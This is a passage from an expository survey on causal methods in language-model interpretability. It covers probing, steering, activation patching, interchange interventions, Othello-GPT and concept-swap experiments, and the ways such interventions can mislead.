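| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |

Removing the same number of random directions lowered performance by at most one point in any layer after the input, so the damage was not just due to removing many directions.

Probes could identify the subject's number almost perfectly in every layer. Yet erasing it from layer 9 onwards made no difference, because by then BERT had copied the information to other words. A probe on the subject at layer 11 would therefore detect information that no longer affected the choice of verb. Erasing number at the hidden verb in layer 8 lowered a probe's accuracy there by 42 points but did not lower BERT's. BERT may still use the verb's number, since later layers could recover it from the rest of the sentence.

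A probe can also make separate codes in a model look like one. One linear probe, trained on BERT's representations of nouns and verbs together, identified the grammatical number of both perfectly. But erasing the directions that carried number in nouns had no effect at the hidden verb, and erasing those for verbs had no effect at the subject. BERT used separate codes for the two, and the single "plural" direction that the probe found was partly an artifact of the probe.

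*Refit the Probe* argues that removing a single direction does not test whether a model needs a piece of information. Lasri and colleagues, for example, had to remove as many as 70 directions from one layer of BERT before linear probes could no longer detect grammatical number. If they had removed only one and seen no effect, they could not have concluded that BERT ignored number.

### Steering and the Golden Gate Bridge

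Steering adds information instead of removing it. Researchers add a vector to the model's activations on any prompt, or fix a feature at a chosen strength, and check whether the output changes as their interpretation of the feature predicts.

The best-known example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024. *Scaling Monosemanticity* found it with a sparse autoencoder that had room for about 34 million features. The paper first tested the feature's specificity, or whether the bridge is present when the feature is active. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 examples on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Whenever the feature was strongly active, the text fitted the feature's description well, and nearly all of the strongest examples mentioned the bridge. Other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere also activated the feature,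 but more weakly.

*Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the feature's name is misleading, because the text is usually not about the bridge when the feature is active. The researchers reply that strong activations affect the model's behaviour most. Both points can be right if most of the feature's activations are weak. The name then describes what the feature does when it is strongly active, which is a narrower claim than saying it represents the bridge whenever it is active.

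Testing the reverse, whether the feature responds whenever the bridge comes up, is harder because nobody can collect an unbiased sample of all the ways to mention a bridge. As a basic check, the researchers gave the model the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian, Greek and Vietnamese. The feature must detect more than the English words, because it had the highest average activation of all the features in each language. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text.

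Finally, they fixed the feature at ten times the highest value it had reached on ordinary text, and Claude began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes how, with the feature turned up, Claude brought up the bridge whatever the user asked.

This proves that the feature can influence the output, but not what it does at normal strengths. It also doesn't distinguish a concept of the bridge from a tendency to produce words like "bridge", "fog" and "San Francisco". Another feature in the study provides better evidence. It responded to a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, and to other faults such as division by zero, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers raised its activation on a correct program, Claude predicted an error message. When they set it far below zero on a faulty program, Claude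 predicted the output the program would have given without the fault. The feature changed Claude's estimate of what a program would do, as one would expect if it stood for something like "this code contains an error".

### Activation patching

Activation patching uses two inputs. Researchers run the model on both, copy some activations from one run into the other, and measure

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{expected answer with the patch}) - P(\text{expected answer without it})$$

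Suppose one prompt asks which city the Colosseum is in, and another asks about the Eiffel Tower. Researchers copy activations from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum one. If the probability of "Paris" rises from 0.01 to 0.61, the effect is 0.60. By repeating this for every word at every layer, they can map which activations carry the information that decides the answer.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) applies the method to a model that works through a problem in a series of internal vectors instead of written steps. The researchers chose pairs of problems that ended with the same input but differed in an intermediate result, and therefore in the answer. Patching the vector at the start of the series changed the answer in 98.7% of cases and produced the other problem's answer in 90.1%. Two steps later, the figures were 91.0% and 71.5%. By the fifth step, patching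 produced the other problem's answer only 0.5% of the time, so the model had finished using the intermediate result.

The second figure in each pair is more informative, because a patch that only damages the computation will also change the answer, but will rarely change it to the other problem's answer.

### Interchange interventions

Patching shows that some activations affect the network's output, but not what they represent. In an interchange intervention, researchers make the same kind of swap, but they first write down a causal model, a hypothesis about the variables the network computes and how they depend on each other. The swap succeeds if the network gives the answer the causal model predicts.

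Take a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that it computes the sum *S* = *a* + *b* and then adds *c*. To test it, researchers run the network on 6 + 1 + 7 and save the activations that they think hold *S*, which should be 7. They then run it on 2 + 3 + 4, where *S* should be 5, and put in the saved activations. The causal model predicts 7 + 4 = 11, which is not the answer to either problem. Other hypotheses about the same activations predict other answers:

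| What the swapped activations carry | Value from 6 + 1 + 7 | Predicted answer to 2 + 3 + 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | none | 9 |
| *a* alone | 6 | 13 |
| *b* alone | 1 | 7 |
| *c* alone | 7 | 12 |
| *a* + *b* | 7 | 11 |
| *b* + *c* | 8 | 10 |
| The final answer | 14 | 14 |

One other explanation remains, which is that the activations carry *a* and *b* separately and a later layer adds them. The network would then also answer 11. A probe can help test this, because if the activations hold only the sum, it should not be able to distinguish 6 + 1 from 3 + 4.

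Researchers repeat the swap over many pairs of inputs and report how often the network's answer matches the prediction. Pairs with the same value of *S* can't distinguish the right activation from an irrelevant one. For example, *S* is 5 in both 2 + 3 + 4 and 1 + 4 + 7, so swapping it should change nothing, and swapping an irrelevant activation would match that prediction too.

Large language models do something similar when they answer without writing down their working. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, examines Claude Opus 4.5 on the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The intermediate results 21 and then 42 became prominent in the activations, followed by the answer, 49. Patching took effect at the same depths, so these numbers were probably steps in the calculation rather than by-products of it.

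### The Othello board

The board game Othello provided an early test of whether a network builds a model of a situation it is never shown. *Emergent World Representations* (Li et al., 2022) describes Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer trained only on lists of moves, each written as one of 60 tokens such as "A4". Nobody gave the network the rules or showed it a board, but more than 99% of the moves it predicts are legal.

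A move in Othello is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the whole board. The natural hypothesis is that the network follows a three-stage causal model, in which the moves so far determine the board and the board determines the legal moves. The alternative is that it learned which moves tend to follow others, without tracking the discs.

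Li and colleagues trained probes to read the contents of each square, then altered the activations until the probes indicated a different board. Suppose a row contains a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, in that order. Black, moving next, can play in the empty square because that traps the white disc. If researchers change the white disc to black in the activations, the move should no longer be legal, unless it traps discs along another line. The network's predictions changed to fit the altered boards, even boards that no legal game could produce. It could not have memorized the legal moves for those boards, so it must have been computing its predictions at least partly from an internal representation of the board.

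In the original study the probes had to be small networks themselves, so they may have been computing part of the answer instead of just reading it from the model. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Nanda and colleagues, largely resolved this doubt by showing that linear probes work well if they classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of "black" or "white". The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so whether a disc belongs to the player about to move matters more than its colour. The network's categories were therefore slightly different from the ones the researchers had first probed for. Adding vectors along the directions found by the linear probes also changed the moves the network predicted.

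Later studies disagree about how unified this internal board is. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and matched their board features to the real squares with up to 99% accuracy. The features were very similar across models. They consider these results much stronger evidence for an internal board. The similarity makes it unlikely that the board is an accident of one network, but the evidence that a model uses its board features comes from the interventions.

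However, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested networks by forcing them off course during games. A network trained on random legal games kept playing almost perfectly, but one trained on championship games failed immediately, presumably because strong players rarely reach such positions. Vafa and colleagues also found that models tend to treat different boards alike when those boards allow the same moves, which suggests that the models represent the board only in as much detail as the task requires. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) identifies individual neurons that follow rules about the board, so the network may produce its moves from many local rules rather than one general procedure for finding legal moves. These findings don't invalidate the intervention results, but they limit what those results show to the networks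 and positions that researchers tested. A high rate of legal moves isn't enough to conclude that a network represents the board internally.

### Swapping a concept midway

The strongest recent experiments apply the same logic to concepts such as countries and animals. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved its capital, or associated Dallas and "capital" directly with Austin.

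To find out, the researchers built a more readable substitute for the model out of 30 million features, and traced how these led to the answer. They tested the resulting hypothesis on Claude itself by suppressing the features for Texas and turning on features for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

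A model may use one such state in different contexts. When Claude added 36 and 59, one feature represented the addition of a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The same feature was active when Claude had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, although the text contained no plus sign. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9 = 18.

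Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their examples from the successes. The examples show that Claude sometimes works this way, but not how often. *ADAG* (2026) repeats the Dallas test on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta. Steering a group of features connected with capital cities changed the answer from "Austin" to "Texas", with a probability of 93%. Steering many of the other groups hardly affected the answer.

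Gurnee and colleagues measured success rates over larger sets of prompts. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated a direction that, averaged over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word later. To swap France for China, they exchanged the activation's amounts along the two words' directions and left the rest unchanged. If the first two numbers in (5, 1, 2) are the amounts of France and China, the swap gives (1, 5, 2).

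With this one change, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave China's capital, language and continent in reply to three different questions about France. Replacing spider with ant in the same way changed the model's answer for the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs" from 8 to 6, although neither the prompt nor the answer named a spider. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

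Swaps succeeded less often in a broader test, which used four questions each for countries, months, animals and number words. Only 76 of the 192 swaps gave the predicted answer, and doubling their strength raised this to 101. Swaps worked most often for countries and least often for number words, and most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present along its direction. The model may not use a general state for small numbers in these tasks, or the researchers' directions may not match the states it does use.

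*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) suggests another reason for caution about these percentages. It treats the answer to a two-step question as a mixture of reasoning through the intermediate step and recalling the answer directly. Suppose the step-by-step route contributes 70% of the probability of "Austin" and direct recall contributes 30%. Perfectly replacing Texas with California then makes "Sacramento" the top answer, with 0.7 against 0.3, and counts as a complete success. If the shares are 40% and 60%, the same replacement leaves "Austin" on top and counts as a complete failure. The model used an internal state for Texas to some extent in both cases. Lindsey and colleagues also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the one through Texas.

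The results extend to models that take images. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports that changing a model's state for a country could redirect its answer to a question that required working out the country's capital as an intermediate step. Changing the states for both the country and the capital redirected more answers.

### Why a fitting answer is better evidence than a change of topic

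Suppose researchers amplify a "France" feature and the model then talks more about France. The feature might represent the country, French food, or the word "France", or it might just raise the probability of a few dozen words that often occur near one another in French contexts. Any of these would have this effect, so the observation hardly distinguishes between them.

Replacing France with China in the model's activations has to lead to "Beijing" after a question about the capital, "Chinese" after one about the language and "Asia" after one about the continent. A general push towards words associated with China would make all three words more likely whatever the question, so something else in the model must combine the swapped state with the question to select the right one. Combining them is much of what people mean by using a concept, since someone who has the concept of a country can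 ask and answer different questions about it.

A sceptic can still offer a simpler explanation. Neel Nanda, who also worked on the Othello board, considers it in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written at Anthropic's invitation. Perhaps the vector for "Paris" is roughly a general "Frenchness" plus something for capital cities. The question would supply the capital-city part, the swap would replace Frenchness with Chineseness, and the two would add up to "Beijing". The swap would then work by word association, without the model looking anything up.

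If this explanation is right, and France and Paris both work through the same Frenchness, then swapping Paris for Beijing should be about as effective in a given layer as swapping France for China. But when Gurnee and colleagues compared the two kinds of swap in Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. So in some layers the model already depended on the country but not yet on the capital. Nanda finds this convincing. However, when Nanda and two colleagues repeated the work on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were about equally effective for some prompts, so word association may be the right explanation in some cases.

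Other examples are harder to explain by association. Sonnet 4.5 completed a couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight", and "fight" was already present in its activations at the start of the line. When the researchers swapped it for "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the swap had also changed the word before the rhyme to suit the new ending. Association with "light" wouldn't favor "morning" over many other words, but "morning" makes sense if "light" comes next.

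Even a swap that gives the predicted answer can mislead, for instance by activating a mechanism the model does not normally use.

### Information that only some tasks use

Whether a model uses a piece of information can depend on what it is doing. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages in languages that the text never named. For a Spanish passage, they could read "Spanish" from the activations during each of four kinds of task, and they swapped it for "French" in all of them:

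- **Naming the language:** the answer changed from "Spanish" to "French".
- **Questions that depend on the language:** asked for a famous author who wrote in it, Claude changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo.
- **Continuing the passage:** Claude went on writing fluent Spanish.
- **Noticing a change of language:** Claude still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted.

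The pattern was similar across eight passages. A probe for "Spanish" would have worked equally well in all four tasks, but the state it read affected only the first two. Claude must have continued the passage using other information about Spanish, which the swap did not change.

This makes it awkward to ask whether Claude has "the" concept of Spanish. Claude can use the state that the swap changed to answer questions about authors and currencies, which it could not do with a mere reflex for producing Spanish. But its abilities to discuss Spanish and to write it appear to depend on partly separate states, and a person who could discuss Spanish but not write it would understand it differently from someone who could do both.

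The same study measured how much of a probe's direction affects the model's answers. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a probe for the unstated intermediate concept by averaging activations from prompts that implied it in different ways. They then split the probe's direction into a part built from their word directions, about 10% to 15% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping along the small part produced the predicted answer 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the swap from indirectly changing the small part. Most of what the probe had picked up about a concept such as China therefore had almost no direct influence on the answer.

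## When a successful intervention misleads

If a model answers "Beijing" after researchers replace France with China in its activations, then the replacement can produce that answer. But the model may not use the activations they changed when it runs without intervention.

### Pushing too hard

When Claude identified itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, the bridge feature was far above its normal range. A network may respond to such values in ways that have nothing to do with its normal workings. Suppose a neuron in a later layer computes

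$$\max(0,\; s - 20)$$

where *s* is the strength of the feature. If *s* never exceeds 10 on ordinary text, the neuron always outputs 0 and contributes nothing. At *s* = 100 it outputs 80, and if its outgoing weights happen to favour words about bridges, the model will start to talk about bridges. The experiment would then have found a connection that no ordinary text ever uses.

The simplest check is to intervene less strongly. If a feature does what researchers think it does, changes within its normal range should have smaller effects of the same kind. When Gurnee and colleagues doubled the strength of their concept swaps, more of them worked, but the additional successes are weaker evidence than the original ones because they required a stronger intervention.

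Even when an intervention gives each activation a normal value, the combination may be abnormal. Suppose two activations always rise and fall together, so that real inputs produce (1, 1) or (5, 5). Copying only the first number from one input to the other gives (5, 1), which no input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that various common interventions produce activations unlike the model's own. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also trigger behaviour that is normally dormant. The paper reduces the problem, though only in simple settings, by penalizing interventions that stray from natural activations along the directions that matter. The penalty also suppresses harmless differences. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains why harmful cases are hard to tell from harmless ones. In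 a real network, nobody knows which interventions succeeded for the right reason, so a method for telling them apart can't be tested against known answers.

A result can be informative even when the intervention puts the model in an unnatural state. When researchers edited the board state inside a network trained on Othello, it predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, even when no legal game could produce that board. A side effect of the edit is unlikely to produce such specific predictions, though it could easily make a model talk more about bridges.

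### A dormant route

An intervention can also mislead when it isn't unusually strong. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a toy network, which the example below adapts to two dimensions.

The network's task is to output the number *x* that it receives. One route carries *x* straight to the output and does all the work. Beside it is a layer with two activations, *h*₁ and *h*₂. The first is a copy of *x* that no later layer reads. The second is always 0, but the network would double any other value and add it to the output:

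$$\text{output} = x + 2h_2$$

The layer's activations are (1, 0) for an input of 1 and (5, 0) for an input of 5. Suppose researchers run the network on 1 and patch in activations from the run on 5. Replacing *h*₁ has no effect because nothing reads it. Replacing *h*₂ has no effect because it is 0 in both runs. But they can also patch along the diagonal direction *v* = (1/√2, 1/√2), which means changing the activations only as far as needed to match the other run's score along *v*:

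$$h' = (1,0) + \big[(4,0)\cdot v\big]\,v = (1,0) + (2,2) = (3,2)$$

The output is now 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, as it would be if this layer normally carried *x* to the output. The first activation differs between the inputs and the second affects the output, but the two are not connected in the network's normal operation. A program that searches for the direction with the largest effect may well find a combination like this.

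To check for this, Makelov and colleagues split the direction into a part that doesn't affect later layers and a part that does, and patch along the second part alone. In the example, this leaves only *h*₂, and the effect disappears.

They applied the check to GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which John gives a drink to Mary. The model has to keep track of whether the repeated name, John, came first or second. They searched for a direction carrying this information in a block of 3,072 neurons that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. The next step reduces the block's output to 768 numbers, so it ignores at least 2,304 dimensions. They also searched the model's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured as the log of the ratio of the two names' probabilities.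 A reduction above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What the researchers patched | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers that changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole block | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
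| The same direction without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole block slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but patching one direction within the block nearly halved it. Most of that drop depended on the part of the direction that later layers ignore. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect, so it is a much better candidate for representing the information the model uses.

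The same mechanism may explain why earlier researchers could change a fact in a model's output by editing a layer's weights, whether or not the fact seemed to be stored in that layer. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway, so a successful edit does not show where the fact is stored.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that a genuine representation can also lie partly in directions that later layers ignore, because changing the input also changes activations along those directions. The check could therefore reject a genuine representation. Their example is the original toy network, whose single layer has activations (*x*, 0, *x*). The third activation carries *x* to the output, but removing the ignored part of its direction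 lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8.

That calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than length 1. A patch along a direction requires length 1, and restoring that length makes the output 5 again. But the misleading direction then also gives 5, so the single-layer network can't show whether the check works. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between genuine and misleading directions is artificial in their toy network, but they think it is real in GPT-2, where the block and the route around it are separate components.

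A better objection to the GPT-2 result, from Wu and colleagues, is that a patch that changes 4.2% of answers has failed to find anything. They had seen success rates of around 85% in an earlier study of another model. The preference measure can also make a patch's effect look larger than it is. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference halves, but the model gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure, arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so three with an effect of this size could change it.

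Neither group thinks the model relies on this block to track the names' positions. Wu and colleagues conclude that the block carries hardly any information about them. Makelov and colleagues find that its activations do differ with the names' positions, but mostly along directions that later layers ignore. The two groups disagree about whether the search found a misleading direction or simply found nothing. Requiring the intervention to change the model's answer would have prevented the mistake here, but the toy example shows that intervening on a misleading direction can also succeed completely.

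### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

To run an interchange intervention, researchers must decide which activations correspond to a variable, such as the sum of two numbers. They often train an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into a new list of numbers, some of which are supposed to represent the variable. They swap those numbers between two inputs, convert the lists back into activations and let the network continue. Usually the map can only rotate the activations, so each new number is a score along some direction, but the theory behind the method allows more complicated maps.

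*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without a restriction on the map, almost any network can be matched to almost any algorithm for the same task. The proof mainly assumes that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output. Roughly, a complicated enough map can then work as a lookup table. The activations identify the inputs, the algorithm determines what the answer should be after the swap, and the map converts the swapped list into activations that produce that answer.

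One experiment used Pythia, a family of small language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The hypothesized algorithm works out the order in which the names occur and uses it to choose the right one. With a flexible map, swaps gave the predicted answer 100% of the time even in untrained models with random weights. These models had not learned to do the task, so the algorithm must have come from the map. Hewitt and Liang's large probe had a similar problem, since it could memorize random labels.

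When the researchers allowed only rotations, success came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and rose roughly in step with the model's own ability at the task. This makes rotations look more trustworthy, but there is growing evidence that networks encode some information in ways that no rotation can isolate. Researchers who allow only rotations will miss that information, while those who allow other transformations too may find things that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma and recommend deciding case by case which transformations to allow.

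Testing the map on new material is another safeguard. In one experiment, a map tested on sentences with names absent from its training had a low success rate. Wu and colleagues similarly criticize an experiment by Makelov and colleagues for fitting a direction to a single pair of facts. Such a direction might not work for any other facts, so they recommend fitting it on many examples and testing it on different ones. Running the same search on an untrained network would also help, because any success there must come from the search.

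Restricting the map to simple functions does not fully solve the problem either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that chooses verb forms correctly. They add one neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, so the model's behavior does not change. A researcher could then patch along a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb's number. Patching from a sentence about a woman into "The man next to the counter" could change the next word from "is" to "are", as if the model used gender to choose between singular and plural verbs. Unlike the dormant activation in the toy network, the direction that controls the verb is one the model normally uses, but the intervention misleads because it joins that direction to an unrelated neuron.

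The paper reports finding such "parasite features" in real models doing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Nobody would believe the hypothesis about gender, but a plausible hypothesis could succeed in the same way without arousing suspicion. Running the same search for an absurd hypothesis would therefore be a useful control. If that search succeeds about as often as the search for the plausible one, neither success is much evidence for its hypothesis.

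The swaps of France for China are less exposed to this problem. Gurnee and colleagues calculated their directions in advance instead of searching for ones that made the swaps work, and they used the same pair for several different questions.

### Features that come from the tool

Sparse autoencoders raise a different worry. Researchers name the features before making any intervention, and the names can look convincing even when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used that description to judge which words activated the feature. In the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for random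 networks as for trained ones, but in the smallest, they worked less well for the random networks.

This is likely because a random network still treats each word consistently. If "bridge" always enters as the same list of numbers, it leaves a recognizable trace in later layers, and the autoencoder can find a "bridge" feature there. When the researchers gave each word a new random list every time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance.

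The features did differ in how many words activated them. Heap and colleagues measured this by the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where *p*ᵢ is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token *i*. A feature that responds only to "bridge" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in the later layers, as one would expect if the features were becoming more abstract. In random models it stayed lower. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing features routinely with those from randomized networks. Their result undermines the argument that a feature is a learned concept because people can easily describe it. It does much less damage to the intervention results, since no change to a single feature would make a random network answer questions about China.

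Even in a trained network, the list of features depends partly on the autoencoder. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes a failure called absorption, in which a feature for "starts with S" stays silent on the word "short". Suppose the direction (1, 0) encodes "starts with S" and (0, 1) encodes everything else about "short", so the word's activations are (1, 1). The autoencoder could reproduce this vector with two features, or with one "short" feature that points along (1, 1). The penalty for using many features favours the single feature. The activations still encode that the word starts with S, but the autoencoder now represents this information as part of the "short" feature.

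A "cow" feature might fail to activate on Highland cattle because a separate feature represents them. A researcher might then conclude that the model has no general concept of a cow. Suppressing the "cow" feature would leave the information about Highland cattle intact, so the model might seem not to use the concept. To detect this problem, called absorption, researchers can train a probe for the property and look for inputs where the probe responds strongly but the feature does not, and where another active feature points partly in the probe's direction.

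Features can also split as the list gets longer. This is useful if a feature for "bank" divides into one for investment banks and one for river banks. But suppose a model represents coloured animals with nine reusable parts, five for colours and four for animals. An autoencoder with enough features might list all 20 combinations, such as "brown cow" and "black horse", separately. The model's concepts would then seem unable to recombine, but only because the autoencoder had not separated them. McCoy and colleagues' tests are better suited to this question because they check whether the parts predict combinations that the researchers withheld.

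Training the same autoencoder again from a different random start can produce a very different list. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of the features recur, although common and clear ones tend to be stable. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, treat this as a problem of identifiability, which is whether the data determine a unique answer. In their simplest example, a network has only two activation patterns, *u* and *v*, each of which occurs half the time. Two accounts of the underlying concepts fit equally well:

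- **First account:** concept *a* is present 3/4 of the time and produces *u* in two thirds of those cases and *v* in the rest. Concept *b* is present 1/4 of the time and always produces *v*.
- **Second account:** concept *c* always produces *u*, and concept *d* always produces *v*. Each is present half the time.

On the first account, *v* occurs 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 = 1/2 of the time, as observed. But when *v* occurs, *a* and *b* are equally likely on the first account, while *d* is certainly present on the second. More data of the same kind will never show which account is right, so we have to assume something about how concepts produce activations. Squires and Ravikumar work out which assumptions are strong enough to give a unique answer.

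Sparse autoencoders can find a unique set of features when the true features are close enough to perpendicular. Barez and colleagues doubt that large language models meet this condition. They describe recent work that trains a model further, together with its autoencoder, to make the features perpendicular. This makes the features easier to recover, but they belong to the altered model, and the original may have organized the same information differently.

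Interventions can help researchers choose between lists. Barez and colleagues suggest testing whether removing a feature removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether its effects match that concept and no other. Absorption can make a genuine feature fail the first test, so researchers who see this failure should look for other features that carry the same information.

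### Neurons, features or neither

Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders largely because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated things, as Sharkey and colleagues reported. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was mostly a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of the original evidence, including an image model in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. The superposition hypothesis requires later neurons to recover the car feature from that combination, but on re-examination, none seemed to do so.

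The essay estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and more modern models.

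The estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata sees this as one job that grew, but someone else might count two. The estimate also depends on whether one includes weak activations, such as a *Titanic* neuron's weak response to stories about other voyages.

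In November 2026, Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. This is compatible with Cammarata's view but weaker, because a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts in different texts.

If neurons are the right unit, concepts are easier to find. Two researchers studying the same model start from the same list of neurons, and they don't need a second network, such as an autoencoder, that might absorb or split features. They would still have to show that a "cow" neuron responds to cows and not to grass, and that the model uses it. They might also find that the concept involves many neurons, each responding to a different kind of cow. If neurons do mix unrelated concepts, researchers need some way to separate them, and any claim about a particular feature should still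 hold after they retrain the autoencoder.

Some of a model's knowledge may not be in any neuron or feature. A chess program might prefer one move because it has compared millions of later positions, without any internal state that represents the reason. Dennett's chess computer, which seems to want its queen out early, is a simpler example. A state that counts how many times a step has been repeated could also be essential to a calculation, yet match nothing in the input that a person could name. A complete list of nameable features would include neither the reason for the chess move nor the counter.

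This possibility weakens the inference from a failed search to a missing concept. It does not undermine the successful swaps, which concern states that researchers did find. Someone who thinks that concepts are abilities could credit a model with a concept that is spread across many small mechanisms, while someone who thinks that concepts are representations would have to say that the model manages without the concept.

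## Does one representation serve across wordings, languages and tasks?

Someone who understands what an opposite is can use that knowledge in conversation, in a French lesson and in a multiple-choice test. If a model represents the concept with a single internal state, researchers should find that it uses the same state in all three. A model that has only learned surface patterns might use one mechanism for pairs of English words and an unrelated one for questions with lettered options.

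A representation is invariant if it stays the same when the wording, language or format changes but the meaning does not. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, write this as

$$f(t(x)) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } t \in \mathcal{T}$$

Here *x* is an input that expresses the concept, *f*(*x*) is the network's representation of the concept, and 𝒯 is a set of changes that preserve the meaning, such as translation. Some part of a useful model's activations might meet this condition, at least roughly, but the activations as a whole can't, because the model has to answer a French question in French.

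A state can be invariant without representing a concept. A cow's photograph shows the same grass whether the caption is in English or French, so a state that tracks grass as a proxy for the cow could be invariant across languages. An invariant state might also have no effect on the output. Researchers therefore have to test whether a state is invariant, whether it tracks a proxy and whether the model uses it, and a state that passes one test may fail another.

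### Function vectors and concept vectors

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, looked for seven relations (opposites, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translations, past tenses and plurals) inside two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen 2.5 models. Each prompt gave a few examples of a relation, such as "hot" with "cold", and then another word for the model to match. The examples were English word pairs, French or Spanish word pairs, or English multiple-choice questions. There were 50 prompts for each relation in each format, or 1,050 in all.

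The researchers examined the models' attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the one the model is processing. Llama 3.1 70B has 5,120 of them. The researchers ranked the heads in two ways.

The first ranking ordered heads by their causal effect, measured with activation patching. The researchers mismatched the words in the examples, pairing "house" with "cold" and "eagle" with "small", and then gave the model "clean" to complete. They replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much this raised the probability of "dirty". Adding up the outputs of the heads with the largest effects gives a function vector.

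For the second ranking, the researchers scored each head on whether its outputs group by relation, whatever the format. They calculated how similar the head's outputs were for each pair of prompts, then correlated these similarities with a list that has a 1 for each pair with the same relation and a 0 for every other pair. Suppose there are four prompts, with opposites and plurals each appearing as word pairs and as multiple-choice questions. A head whose outputs are alike only when the relation is the same scores 1, and a head whose outputs are alike only when the format is the same scores −0.5. Adding up the outputs of the highest-scoring heads gives a concept vector.

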